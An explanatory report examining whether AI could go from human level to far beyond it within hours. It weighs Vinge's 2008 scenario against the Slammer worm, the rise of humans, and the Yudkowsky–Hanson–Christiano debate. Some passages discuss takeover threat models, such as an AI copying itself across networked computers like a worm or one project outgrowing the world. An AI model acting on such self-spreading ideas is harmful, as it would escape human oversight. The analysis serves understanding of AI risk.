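# Hard takeoff within hours: could deliberate research transform the world that fast?

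## What is a hard takeoff, and how fast is "hard"?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a very short time and without obvious warning. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, suggested in a talk to the Accelerating Change conference that the transition might take less than 100 hours (Vinge, 2005). In a June 2008 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined it starting with a research group that tries out the possible settings of its general theory until one experiment finally succeeds and the world is transformed within hours.

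Nobody has observed such an event, and people who have thought about it for decades disagree on whether it could happen. In the same June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks flatly rejected the idea. He expects machines to grow more intelligent generation by generation, so that the singularity will be "a period, not an event" (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008, *The Singularity*). The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from writers using the same words in different senses.

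### Singularity, explosion, takeoff

The oldest of these words is "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used it to mean the creation, through technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, after which the old ways of predicting events stop working. He listed several routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The name is an analogy with singularities in mathematics, where some regularity breaks down, and in physics, where the rules change, but it doesn't require anything to become infinite. Other writers have since used the term much more broadly. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible that progress will literally become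 infinitely fast at some date. This report uses Vinge's sense from here on.

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that human intelligence would soon be left far behind. He did not spell out the repetition this depends on, but Toby Ord does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026): a first AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the last.

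"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond it, whatever its cause. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and Vinge thought people might never agree on when one had begun or ended. A hard takeoff is very short and has no obvious precursors.

An intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff can each occur without the other, although Good's feedback process is the usual explanation for why a takeoff would be hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the hard takeoff, now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by human researchers may produce leaps large enough for one before any machine improves itself, according to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

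### The durations people have in mind

While debating the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists Bostrom's three classes: a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom measured the time from a system of roughly human level to one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines a hard takeoff more loosely, as one that can take up to months.

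Current usage is even looser. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a classic "fast" view, in which AI that fully automates AI research leads to unfathomably superhuman AI within months, and a "slow" view, in which the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Tom Davidson's forecast is close to the slow view. According to Scott Alexander's review, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

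| Writer | Label | Duration | What the clock measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 | hard | perhaps under 100 hours | the complete transition through the singularity |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | fast | weeks or hours | a local rise to something far smarter than anything else around |
| Bostrom, 2014 | fast | minutes, hours or days | roughly human level to far beyond all humanity combined |
| LessWrong wiki | hard | minutes, days or months | a threshold, often human level, to superintelligence |
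| Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal* | fast | months | full automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI |
| Davidson, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* | "slow", a label he rejects | about three years, then up to one more | 20 per cent of jobs to all jobs, then to clearly superhuman AI |

Three years is about 26,000 hours, some 260 times Vinge's figure. Bostrom would call Cotra's "fast" takeoff of months "moderate". The starting points differ too, since Davidson starts counting while people still do most of the work and Bostrom starts later. Someone who predicts a "fast takeoff" today may well think Vinge's hours absurd. Even a good argument that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a year gives little support to the claim that it could do so over a weekend.

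"Slow" is an even more confusing term. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, far above the world economy's historical growth rates. The forum essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes speaking of smooth and sharp takeoffs, or of soft and hard ones.

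### Speed, discontinuity and locality

"Hard" mixes three properties, so changing the label will not fix every problem with the term. The LessWrong wiki defines a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local.

The first property is short duration, measured in clock time. The second is discontinuity, a break from the earlier trend. Barnett's catalogue reproduces a usable definition from Katja Grace, who studies the history of technology for clues about AI. A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what people would have expected from past trends. Its size is the number of years of ordinary progress that would have brought the same gain. If a score has risen by 5 points a year and a new method adds 50 at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The third property is locality, which means that one project, or a few, pulls ahead of the rest of the world.

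Hanson expects speed without the other two. He thinks AI will eventually bring extremely fast change, with the world economy doubling on a timescale of months, but that the change will build gradually and spread across many projects, with no single system outstripping the rest. According to the catalogue, whether a change counts as a discontinuity depends on how much history one extrapolates from. Progress was much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster who knew only the eighteenth century would have called the industrial revolution a discontinuity. Hanson sees it as one in a series of such accelerations.

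A case adapted from Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) illustrates discontinuity alone. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is improving itself so slowly that it will need another fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. If a surprising new method produced this AI decades ahead of the trend, its arrival would be a large discontinuity, but the takeoff that followed would last half a century. If the inventors published the method at once, every laboratory would take part in that takeoff.

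A takeoff can be local, meaning that one project outgrows the rest of the world combined, without being fast or breaking from trend. Suppose a company starts with 1 per cent of the world's AI capability, on some agreed measure, and increases it by 40 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 20 per cent. If neither rate changes, the company will have more capability than all the others combined after about thirty years.

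People often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for all three. A benchmark score that jumps within a month is evidence of discontinuity in that score, but it is little evidence of whether one laboratory could keep the lead or how long it would take to get from human level to superintelligence.

Vinge's phrase "without obvious precursors" introduces a separate issue, whether people see the event coming, which depends partly on the observers. In a simple model that Sandberg bases on a sketch by Yudkowsky, machine intelligence rises in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, while human intelligence stays fixed. People are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence well below their own, so the machines seem to improve along a curve more like e^(a+bt), flat for a long time and then very steep as they near the human range. Observers in this model are astonished even though the machines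 never sped up, so surprise is weak evidence of a break in the underlying trend.

### Three durations

Vinge's 2008 scenario has three periods, which we can call the search, the capability rise and the world change. During the search, researchers try settings without yet finding one that gives the breakthrough. The capability rise runs from the first successful experiment to a system far beyond human ability. During the world change, that system's effects spread through networks, institutions and the physical world.

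"Within hours" describes only the rise in capability and the change in the world. Vinge sets no limit on the research that comes first. His research group could have worked for an afternoon or for thirty years before an experiment succeeded, so the long, slow history of AI research does not by itself count against him. The rise in capability and the change in the world must both happen within hours, however. If a system went from human level to far beyond it in ten hours, but then needed ten years to change much outside the laboratory, that would be a hard takeoff in Bostrom's sense, but the world would not have been transformed within hours.

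Writers today who expect very rapid progress often treat these two periods separately. On the fast view Cotra describes, physical technology hardly improves while the AI systems improve themselves, and the great inventions come over the following months, weeks or days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes decades of scientific and technological development compressed into years or months. That would be an enormous upheaval, but it would still take far longer than hours.

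### What it means to explore a parameter space

A parameter space is the set of all combinations of settings that a theory or design leaves open. For example, a baker who keeps the flour fixed might vary five quantities in a bread recipe: the water, salt, yeast, rising time and oven heat. Each possible loaf is then one point in a five-dimensional space. With ten values for each quantity, there are 100,000 possible loaves. Baking one an hour, day and night, would take more than eleven years, and a sixth quantity with ten values would raise that to more than a century. Real bakers instead taste a loaf, guess which quantity was off, and change that one. Whether researchers can do the same depends on whether the failures near a success give any hint that it is close.

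In AI research the "loaf" is usually a trained model, a program whose behaviour depends on internal numbers called weights. The largest models have many billions of them. Training sets the weights automatically. The computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the errors, and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. Before training starts, people have to choose such things as how large the model should be, which examples to use, and how big each nudge should be. These choices correspond to the baker's water and salt. Engineers commonly call the weights "parameters" and the choices "hyperparameters", so Vinge's phrase about a group exploring the parameter space of its general theory can mislead. The most natural reading is that the group varies the choices, not the weights, and runs the training again for each combination it tries.

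Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the time to train a new leading AI system at about three months, so a single experiment can take that long. In a scenario like Vinge's, the hours are counted only from when an experiment has worked. The training time before that is part of the search, even for the run that succeeds.

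## What did Vinge argue in 2008?

*Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) is a seven-page essay that mainly argues that greater-than-human intelligence is likely to arrive. Vinge treats the speed of its arrival as a side issue, and he spends only a few sentences on a research group that transforms the world.

### The essay around the passage

Zorpette and colleagues gave Vinge the last word in their special report. He repeated his 1993 statement that, barring a catastrophe, he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He expected it to come from some mixture of five developments, four of which he had listed in 1993. The fifth, which he called Digital Gaia, is a world full of tiny networked processors that together amount to a superhuman being.

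As evidence, Vinge pointed to two trends, the long tendency of life towards greater complexity and the exponential improvement of computer hardware. He conceded that using trends for outright forecasting invites embarrassment, and claimed only that these two raise the possibility of a singularity. Brooks had suggested that computation may be the wrong way to think about what brains do. Vinge conceded that this, if right, could stop the whole development, but added that much of the relevant research does not depend on formal computation.

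Little of this suggests a sudden event. Vinge borrowed an image from Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do form a continent and the sea of automation slowly rises around it. By the end of the 1900s the continent had become an archipelago. He also thought that if the singularity came through the internet, people might still be arguing afterwards about whether it had happened. In this part of the essay, he comes closest to discussing speed when he answers the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans with "Yes, but only briefly," without saying how brief.

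Vinge also presented a hard takeoff as one possibility, and wrote that it "would probably be the result of intentional research". He based the idea partly on the known speed of malicious software, citing the Slammer worm, and partly on an analogy with the rise of humans among the animals.

Vinge writes of "the possibility" of a hard takeoff and says we "might" experience the runaway. He uses "probably" about the cause, saying that if such a thing happened, deliberate research would probably have brought it about. His sentences therefore don't support Gizmodo's introduction, which presented them as a prediction that the singularity will probably be a hard takeoff.

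### The argument in steps

Vinge never set the argument out formally. It needs at least the following steps, and he supplies only some of them.

1. Researchers can build a system that is as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. (Stated, as an "if".)
2. They would probably do so through a deliberate search, trying one version of their theory after another until an experiment works. (Stated.)
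3. The last failed experiment and the first successful one differ enormously in their results. The failure gives nothing remarkable, and the success gives a system that is far beyond human ability or soon gets there. (Unstated.)
4. Software can spread across the world's networked computers in minutes. (Stated, with Slammer as the example.)
5. The new system can run on many of those computers, and it becomes more capable by doing so. (Unstated.)
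6. Early humans could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. (Stated.)
7. A system that far beyond us might have a similar advantage in speed over us. (Stated.)
8. That advantage is large enough to bring a transformation of the world down to hours, and nothing outside the computers holds it up. (Unstated.)

Conclusion: one successful experiment could transform the world within hours.

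Vinge concludes only that this *could* happen, so the steps don't have to be likely, as long as they can all be true together. That makes the argument hard to refute but the conclusion rather weak. Someone deciding how much to worry needs probabilities, and Vinge gives none. If, for illustration, each of the three unstated steps had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight, before counting any doubt about the stated steps.

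Deliberate search explains who would cause the takeoff and roughly how, but it gives no reason to expect a fast one, because a group can search deliberately for decades and then find something that improves slowly. The argument that the takeoff would happen within hours has to rest on the worm and the animals.

### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without help from users. The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a related product. Microsoft had already released a fix, but tens of thousands of machines still had the flaw.

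Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer study by the same six researchers, put the number of infected machines at 75,000 or more and explained that the worm spread so fast because it was small and didn't wait for replies. Its 376 bytes of code, with the necessary addressing information, fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and one packet was enough to take over a vulnerable machine. Each infected computer then picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy to each.

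The Code Red worm of 2001 tried to connect to each address and had to wait for a reply or a timeout, and its population took 37 minutes to double. Only the bandwidth of each infected machine's internet connection limited how fast Slammer could send packets. Early on, an infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second on average, and the researchers saw one reach 26,000.

A rough calculation from these figures comes close to the measured doubling time. The internet's addressing system allowed about 4.3 billion addresses. If 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, about one random packet in 57,000 would reach one. An infected machine sending 4,000 packets a second would therefore find a new vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds. If every infected machine infects others at that average rate, the number of infected machines doubles in about 10 seconds, close to the 8.5 seconds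 that the researchers measured.

To get from one infected machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, since 2^16 is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds each, that comes to about 138 seconds. Slammer could not keep up this pace to the end, partly because more and more of its packets landed on machines that already had it. Moore and colleagues used a standard model for this, which can be written as

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/V)

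where N is the number of infected machines, V is the number of vulnerable ones and r is the growth rate at the start. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When half the machines have the worm, each copy finds new victims at only half the original rate. With Slammer's figures, the model gives about 165 seconds to reach 90 per cent, some 28 seconds more than uninterrupted doubling would need.

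So crowding explains only a short delay, and congestion slowed the worm more. Moore and colleagues found that the worm's traffic followed the model very closely until it abruptly levelled off. The copies were sending so much traffic that they filled their shared links, and some networks shut down under the load. According to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, the clean exponential phase covered about the first 40 seconds. That presumably means the first 40 seconds that monitors could see, because five doublings in that time would turn a single machine into only 32 copies. After about three minutes the worm had reached its full rate of more than 55 million packets a second, and further infections added little.

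Nobody knows exactly when Slammer reached the 90 per cent mark. Because of two mistakes in the worm's code for generating random addresses, many copies never probed the addresses that the researchers were watching, so ten minutes is an upper limit. Vinge, if anything, understated the worm's speed. In a March 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that Slammer had taken about 20 minutes to saturate its targets.

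Slammer does show that software can spread over existing machines in minutes, much faster than people can respond. Within an hour many network operators were blocking its packets, but by then it had long since reached almost every machine it could. It did this with a few hundred bytes of faulty code and no intelligence.

However, the 75,000th copy of the worm could do exactly what the first could, and later copies added less and less because they had to share bandwidth with earlier ones. For a system to become smarter by spreading, many copies together would have to accomplish things that one copy could not. Whether more computers make a program more intelligent depends on the program, and Slammer is not evidence either way.

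Slammer's small size also makes it a poor guide to how fast a large AI system could copy itself. A model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, occupies 200 gigabytes, about 500 million times as much as Slammer's packet. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, one copy would take almost four and a half hours to arrive, and sixteen doublings at that pace would take about three days. Data centres have much faster links, but most of the world's computers could not run such a model.

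Slammer cut off many sites from the internet, caused airlines to cancel flights and put cash machines out of service. Moore and colleagues thought a worm with a destructive payload could have done far more damage. Disrupting the world's computers in ten minutes is still very different from transforming the world in a few hours.

### Humans among the animals

The analogy with early humans is meant to supply the large difference in ability that the Slammer example lacks. Vinge had already explained the analogy in 1993. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Under selection, creatures test a new trait by living or dying with it, so that, as he put it, the world acts as its own simulator. People can run the test in their heads, which lets them solve many problems "thousands of times faster" than selection could. He expected machines that run such simulations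 at much higher speeds to have a similar advantage over us.

In the interview with Orban, Vinge made clear he was thinking of paleolithic people, long before farming or industry. Evolution takes many generations to produce an animal that hunts a new prey, but a band of humans could learn to hunt it far sooner. He speculated that something smarter than us would have an "equivalent speed up".

Put as a proportion, the argument is:

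(time selection needs) ÷ (time people need) = (time people need) ÷ (time a superhuman system needs)

If natural selection takes 10,000 years to adapt a predator to new prey, and people learn to catch that prey in 10 years, people are 1,000 times faster. A system with the same advantage over us would do in under four days what takes us 10 years. We can convert this ratio into a number of hours only if we specify the system's job and how long people would need to do it.

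| Time people would need | 1,000 times faster | 10,000 times faster | 100,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 hours | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 years | 3.7 days | 9 hours | 53 minutes |
| 100 years | 5 weeks | 3.7 days | 9 hours |
| 100,000 years | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |

Vinge's "thousands of times" belongs in the first column or a little to the right of it. At that speed-up, a transformation could happen within hours only if people could manage it by themselves in a few years at most, which seems a very modest transformation. If the job is instead as big as the rise of humans, the precedent Vinge chose, and that rise took something like 100,000 years, it would still take a century at a thousandfold speed-up. A larger ratio or a smaller job could reduce the time to hours, but the analogy gives no reason to assume either.

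It is also not obvious why the ratio should repeat. It comes from a single case, in which the speedup came from people replacing a slow test in the world with a quick test in the imagination. Machines that ran the imagined test a thousand times faster would speed up only that part of the work. A hunter who thinks a thousand times faster still has to walk to the herd to find out whether the plan works. Machines would get the full speedup only where the simulation was accurate enough to make the real trial unnecessary.

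Hanson had raised a related objection in a September 1998 debate on the Extropians email list about Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of whatever does the thinking. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

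Hal Finney replied that weak computers may matter little until their power passes some threshold, and that in 1998 they might still have contributed too little to show up in the figures. That answers the point about computers fairly well, but not the point about brains. If people with much the same brains changed the world slowly for most of prehistory and quickly in recent centuries, their intelligence alone can't have set the pace. Accumulated knowledge, larger populations and better tools presumably explain much of the speedup. Hanson also supposed, for the sake of argument, that total computing power sets the pace of growth. On the trends of the time, that implied a doubling perhaps every two years, and he doubted this was fast enough for Vinge.

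The analogy is more convincing without the claim that takeoff would take hours. Vinge told Orban that humans would have looked "preternaturally fast" to the local animals. Early humans took a very long time by the clock, but they were fast compared with how quickly those animals could adapt. Human institutions often need years to adapt to something new, so a takeoff lasting several months could put us in much the same position as those animals, and Vinge's fear of it would be just as reasonable.

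In the interview, Vinge combined his two examples, Slammer and early humans, to argue that a superhuman intelligence with a network to run on might bootstrap itself rapidly, so that the change would come "in an afternoon" rather than over decades. Slammer did spread in less than an afternoon, but it gained no intelligence. Early humans were far more intelligent than their rivals, yet they took many thousands of years to change the world. To get both the speed and the intelligence, Vinge has to assume, without evidence from either example, that a mind can make itself much smarter by spreading over more computers.

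### How firmly Vinge held the view

Vinge's confidence in a hard takeoff and the scenario he had in mind both changed over the years. In 1993 he thought the singularity would probably come faster than any technical revolution so far. He wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it arrived, and admitted that he had only analogies to offer. The 1993 essay already described researchers adjusting parameters, but the result surprises them, whereas the group in the 2008 version is looking for it.

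Vinge came closest to predicting a hard takeoff during the 1998 debate. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" if the singularity came through AI. He then ranked the outcomes as if he were betting on them, though he called such a bet "really foolish". He put a "very hard takeoff" first, followed by a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Enhanced human intelligence tied for third with a gradual merging of humanity and its technology into one superorganism. He expected the merging to produce a very gentle takeoff.

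This ranking supports the 2008 passage less than it might seem to, because the first outcome in a list of five or more can have a probability well below one half. The very hard takeoff Vinge favoured also involved "fine-grained distribution", meaning great numbers of small connected processors, which is closer to his later Digital Gaia than to a laboratory experiment. Hanson pressed Vinge for the reasoning behind his views on speed, got little, and complained that Vinge was not willing to elaborate on them or defend them.

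Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, still spoke of reasons for granting a hard takeoff "plausibility -- even likelihood". Gizmodo's "probably" would have summarized that talk more fairly than it did the essay. By March 2008 he was more careful. He told Orban that a hard takeoff was "imaginable", but that he was not saying it would happen. He said most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought it terribly unlikely, though he found it less implausible than they did. He was not hoping for it, because a transition of about a hundred hours sounded "very scary" to him and he preferred one slow enough for people to influence.

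Two years after the essay, in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still called the rise of humans the most recent event of this kind, but he had come to think that the Cambrian Explosion might be more like what was happening. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex new forms of life appeared over millions of years. Vinge thought the coming era could see as much variety and change "in decades".

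The new comparison involves an even larger speed-up than the old one, but it still implies a transition lasting decades because the original event was so long. Compressing three million years into thirty, for example, means going 100,000 times faster. The comparison also suggests a different kind of change, in which many kinds of mind appear alongside one another, though Vinge wondered whether the earliest would block the rest. A takeoff lasting hours could still happen within those decades, so this doesn't amount to a retraction, but the precedent he now thought most fitting no longer suggested that speed.

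He did not abandon the earlier idea. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), he called paths that lead to a very quick transition "probably dangerous" and referred readers to his 2008 essay for more on hard and soft takeoffs. In a later conversation with Marshall, he said his overall opinion had not changed very much over the years. The internet route seemed to him a plausible soft takeoff, and the others might be hard or soft, perhaps depending on whether a military arms race was under way. When Marshall asked whether a hard or a soft takeoff was more likely, Vinge did not choose.

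## How could a single experiment make the difference?

Vinge's scenario needs the first successful experiment to produce enormously better results than the last failed one, even though the two may differ in only one setting. This could happen if a system with even one bad setting hardly works. Suppose the group's theory is right in outline, so the researchers know which quantities matter, but several of their settings are still wrong. Their results would stay poor until all the settings were right at once.

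### Products and sums

A baker can get the flour, water, salt and yeast exactly right and still end up with wet dough if the oven is cold. Similarly, when factors are multiplied together, one factor close to zero keeps the result close to zero. Suppose an AI system's performance is the product of five factors, each of which is 0.01 when its setting is wrong and 0.9 when it is right. With four settings right, the system scores 0.9^4 × 0.01, or about 0.0066. Correcting the fifth raises the score to 0.9^5, or about 0.59, which is 90 times as high.

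In a decathlon, by contrast, athletes add up their points from ten events, so someone who fails in the pole vault loses only the points for that event. If the AI system's performance is the average of the same five numbers, the last correction raises it from 0.72 to 0.90, an increase no larger than each earlier correction produced.

| Settings right | Product of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
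| 0 | 0.0000000001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.000000009 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.0000008 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Even in the product column, the last correction isn't special. Every correction multiplies the score by 90, and whichever one the researchers make last looks like the breakthrough. A group with tests sensitive enough to detect the tiny early scores would see rapid, regular progress and know it was getting close, while a group that couldn't tell 0.00007 from zero would see almost nothing until the end.

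The search also takes longer when the tests are less sensitive. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. Researchers who can measure small improvements can adjust one setting at a time and finish within 50 experiments. If every failure looks the same, a success would come as a surprise, but researchers may have to try most of the 100,000 combinations to find it.

Vinge's scenario therefore needs a theory good enough to narrow the search a great deal, but not to produce an impressive partial success. If the theory leaves three plausible values for each of five settings, the group has 243 combinations to try. It could try them all in eight months at one experiment a day, but would need about sixty years if each experiment took three months and had to finish before the next began.

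The example also doesn't explain why the jump should end far above human ability. A score of 0.59 could just as well correspond to a mediocre system. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that computer hardware was far ahead of the theory of AI, so there was already a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that a new method could use at once. Suppose that performance is the quality of the method multiplied by the amount of hardware, with human level at 1. A poor method of quality 0.0001 on 1,000 units of hardware gives 0.1. If one experiment raises the quality to 1, performance goes directly from 0.1 to 1,000, far above human level.

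### The case for a simple core

People have argued since 2008 about whether intelligence depends on one key ingredient or on many separate abilities. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes one extreme, in which a single key insight separates pattern matching from true intelligence. AI would then go from far below human level to human level or beyond once somebody had that insight.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for something like this is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and their brains have much the same overall anatomy, but only humans build spacecraft. In 2008 he took this as a slight hint of a threshold at which a few final changes turn a fairly good mind into an amazing one. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and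 chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The second increase made a huge difference to the world, although the first had made little.

Yudkowsky himself recognized some of the argument's weak points. Evolution can't build a brain that won't work until a missing part is added, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. The human and chimpanzee lines have also been separate for millions of years, long enough for many changes to accumulate.

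Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) broadened the argument by asking how much more intelligence a mind can gain by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. If each gain required exponentially more effort than the last, the process would soon stall. He argues that human evolution did not follow this pattern, because going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified, but thinks a more careful one leads to roughly the same conclusion.

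This is better evidence for Good's feedback process than for a decisive last step. If each stage of human evolution took broadly similar effort, then no single change made the difference.

The comparison with chimpanzees also gives the wrong timescale for Vinge. Alexander matches the 500 million years since the Cambrian with the history of AI since 1955, so the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. He admits the comparison is forced. But if we accept it, Vinge's 100 hours would correspond to only about 80,000 years of evolution, a small part of the path from our common ancestor with chimpanzees to us.

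The most detailed recent case for a simple core comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. The whole brain's design has to be simple enough to fit into a rather small genome. With that same design, unmodified, people invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex makes this possible, so he concludes that at least one major discovery about learning has yet to be made.

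Byrnes does not think that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects a small group to find a different, brain-like method instead. His estimates for what follows are strikingly low:

- **Research effort:** between 0 and 30 person-years from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, which by his account puts the same step at millions of person-years. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years, and a hundred in under four months if they could divide it perfectly.
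- **Computing:** roughly one gaming graphics chip for a system with human-level ability and speed. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from that period, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22.
- **Time:** two years at most, and possibly almost none. Byrnes thinks researchers would in practice use at least ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks. He doesn't rule out that a single run could pass both the first impressive results and superintelligence, perhaps within the same week.

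That last possibility is the closest any of these writers comes to Vinge's scenario. It doesn't depend on the system improving itself, because ordinary training would be enough. The new system would still need time to learn. Byrnes imagines it spending a day on an unfamiliar subject, such as cryptocurrency, before it understood the subject better than any human expert. He calls the figure of 0 to 30 person-years a rough guess. His estimate for computing depends on his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend that estimate in the post.

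A commenter under the post objected that natural selection keeps changes that help immediately, so the brain's method presumably consists of many innovations, each useful without the later ones. Another commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines, all of which ran, but someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could likewise succeed suddenly, even though evolution took hundreds of millions of years of small steps to produce the design.

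### The case for many pieces

Hanson thinks intelligence is more like the decathlon. In the 2008 debate he described an imaginary company, UberTool, that chooses a set of tools that help improve one another and spends millions improving them together. He accepted that tools can sometimes improve one another very quickly, but argued that these episodes usually end soon and that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

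He still held this view in later conversations and essays. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a summary by the AI Impacts research project on the future of AI, he argues that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general. He expects intelligence to improve through many small changes, as living things and industrial economies do, although academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence. He interprets the evidence about human origins as showing that several modest improvements to the brain made language and culture possible, without any clear difference in its architecture.

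If Hanson is right about human origins, most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from the slow accumulation of knowledge, so the gap is much weaker evidence about brains than Yudkowsky supposes. Hanson's account doesn't rule out machines advancing faster than humans did, however, because an AI system that can already read what people have written might skip much of that accumulation.

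Hanson (2023) argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* that for a project to suddenly overtake the world, it needs an advance that comes in one big lump, improves abilities very broadly, and stays secret within the project for a long time. He thinks each of these is quite rare for a technology, and all three together rarer still. But a takeoff within hours would need only the first two, because the project wouldn't have to keep its secret for long.

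AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also finds that large jumps in technology have been rare. It excludes cases where a measure rises from zero for the first time, since that presumably happens once for everything people measure. The low rate will therefore reassure people less if they think of superintelligence as a new kind of thing, as powered flight once was, than if they think of it as a higher score on an existing measure.

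### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano's objection, from a 2018 essay, is that a slightly worse version of something is nearly always easier to build, so somebody builds it first. If it is almost as useful, people use it, and the better version arrives in a world that has already changed. This argument doesn't depend on how many pieces intelligence has. Christiano thought it had a great record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But according to Alexander, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

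The objection implies that Vinge's group should already have produced something remarkable in the experiment before the successful one. If a system nearly as good had come out a year earlier, the last experiment would not transform the world by itself.

Christiano argues that chimpanzees don't fit this pattern because evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so some simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that develops brilliant products for years without a sales department. When the company finally creates one, its sales shoot up overnight, but only because its managers had ignored an obvious improvement. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early.

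This assumes that researchers quickly notice breakthroughs within their reach. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo replies that people can take a long time to notice big breakthroughs, so AI could advance in jumps because of human failings, much as evolution did because of its own limitations. A commenter thought it rather wild to expect progress to be more sudden when researchers are worse at their jobs. But Ngo pointed out that computing power keeps accumulating while researchers overlook the key idea. A group that finds the idea late can use all that hardware at once, even if many small improvements lead up to the idea.

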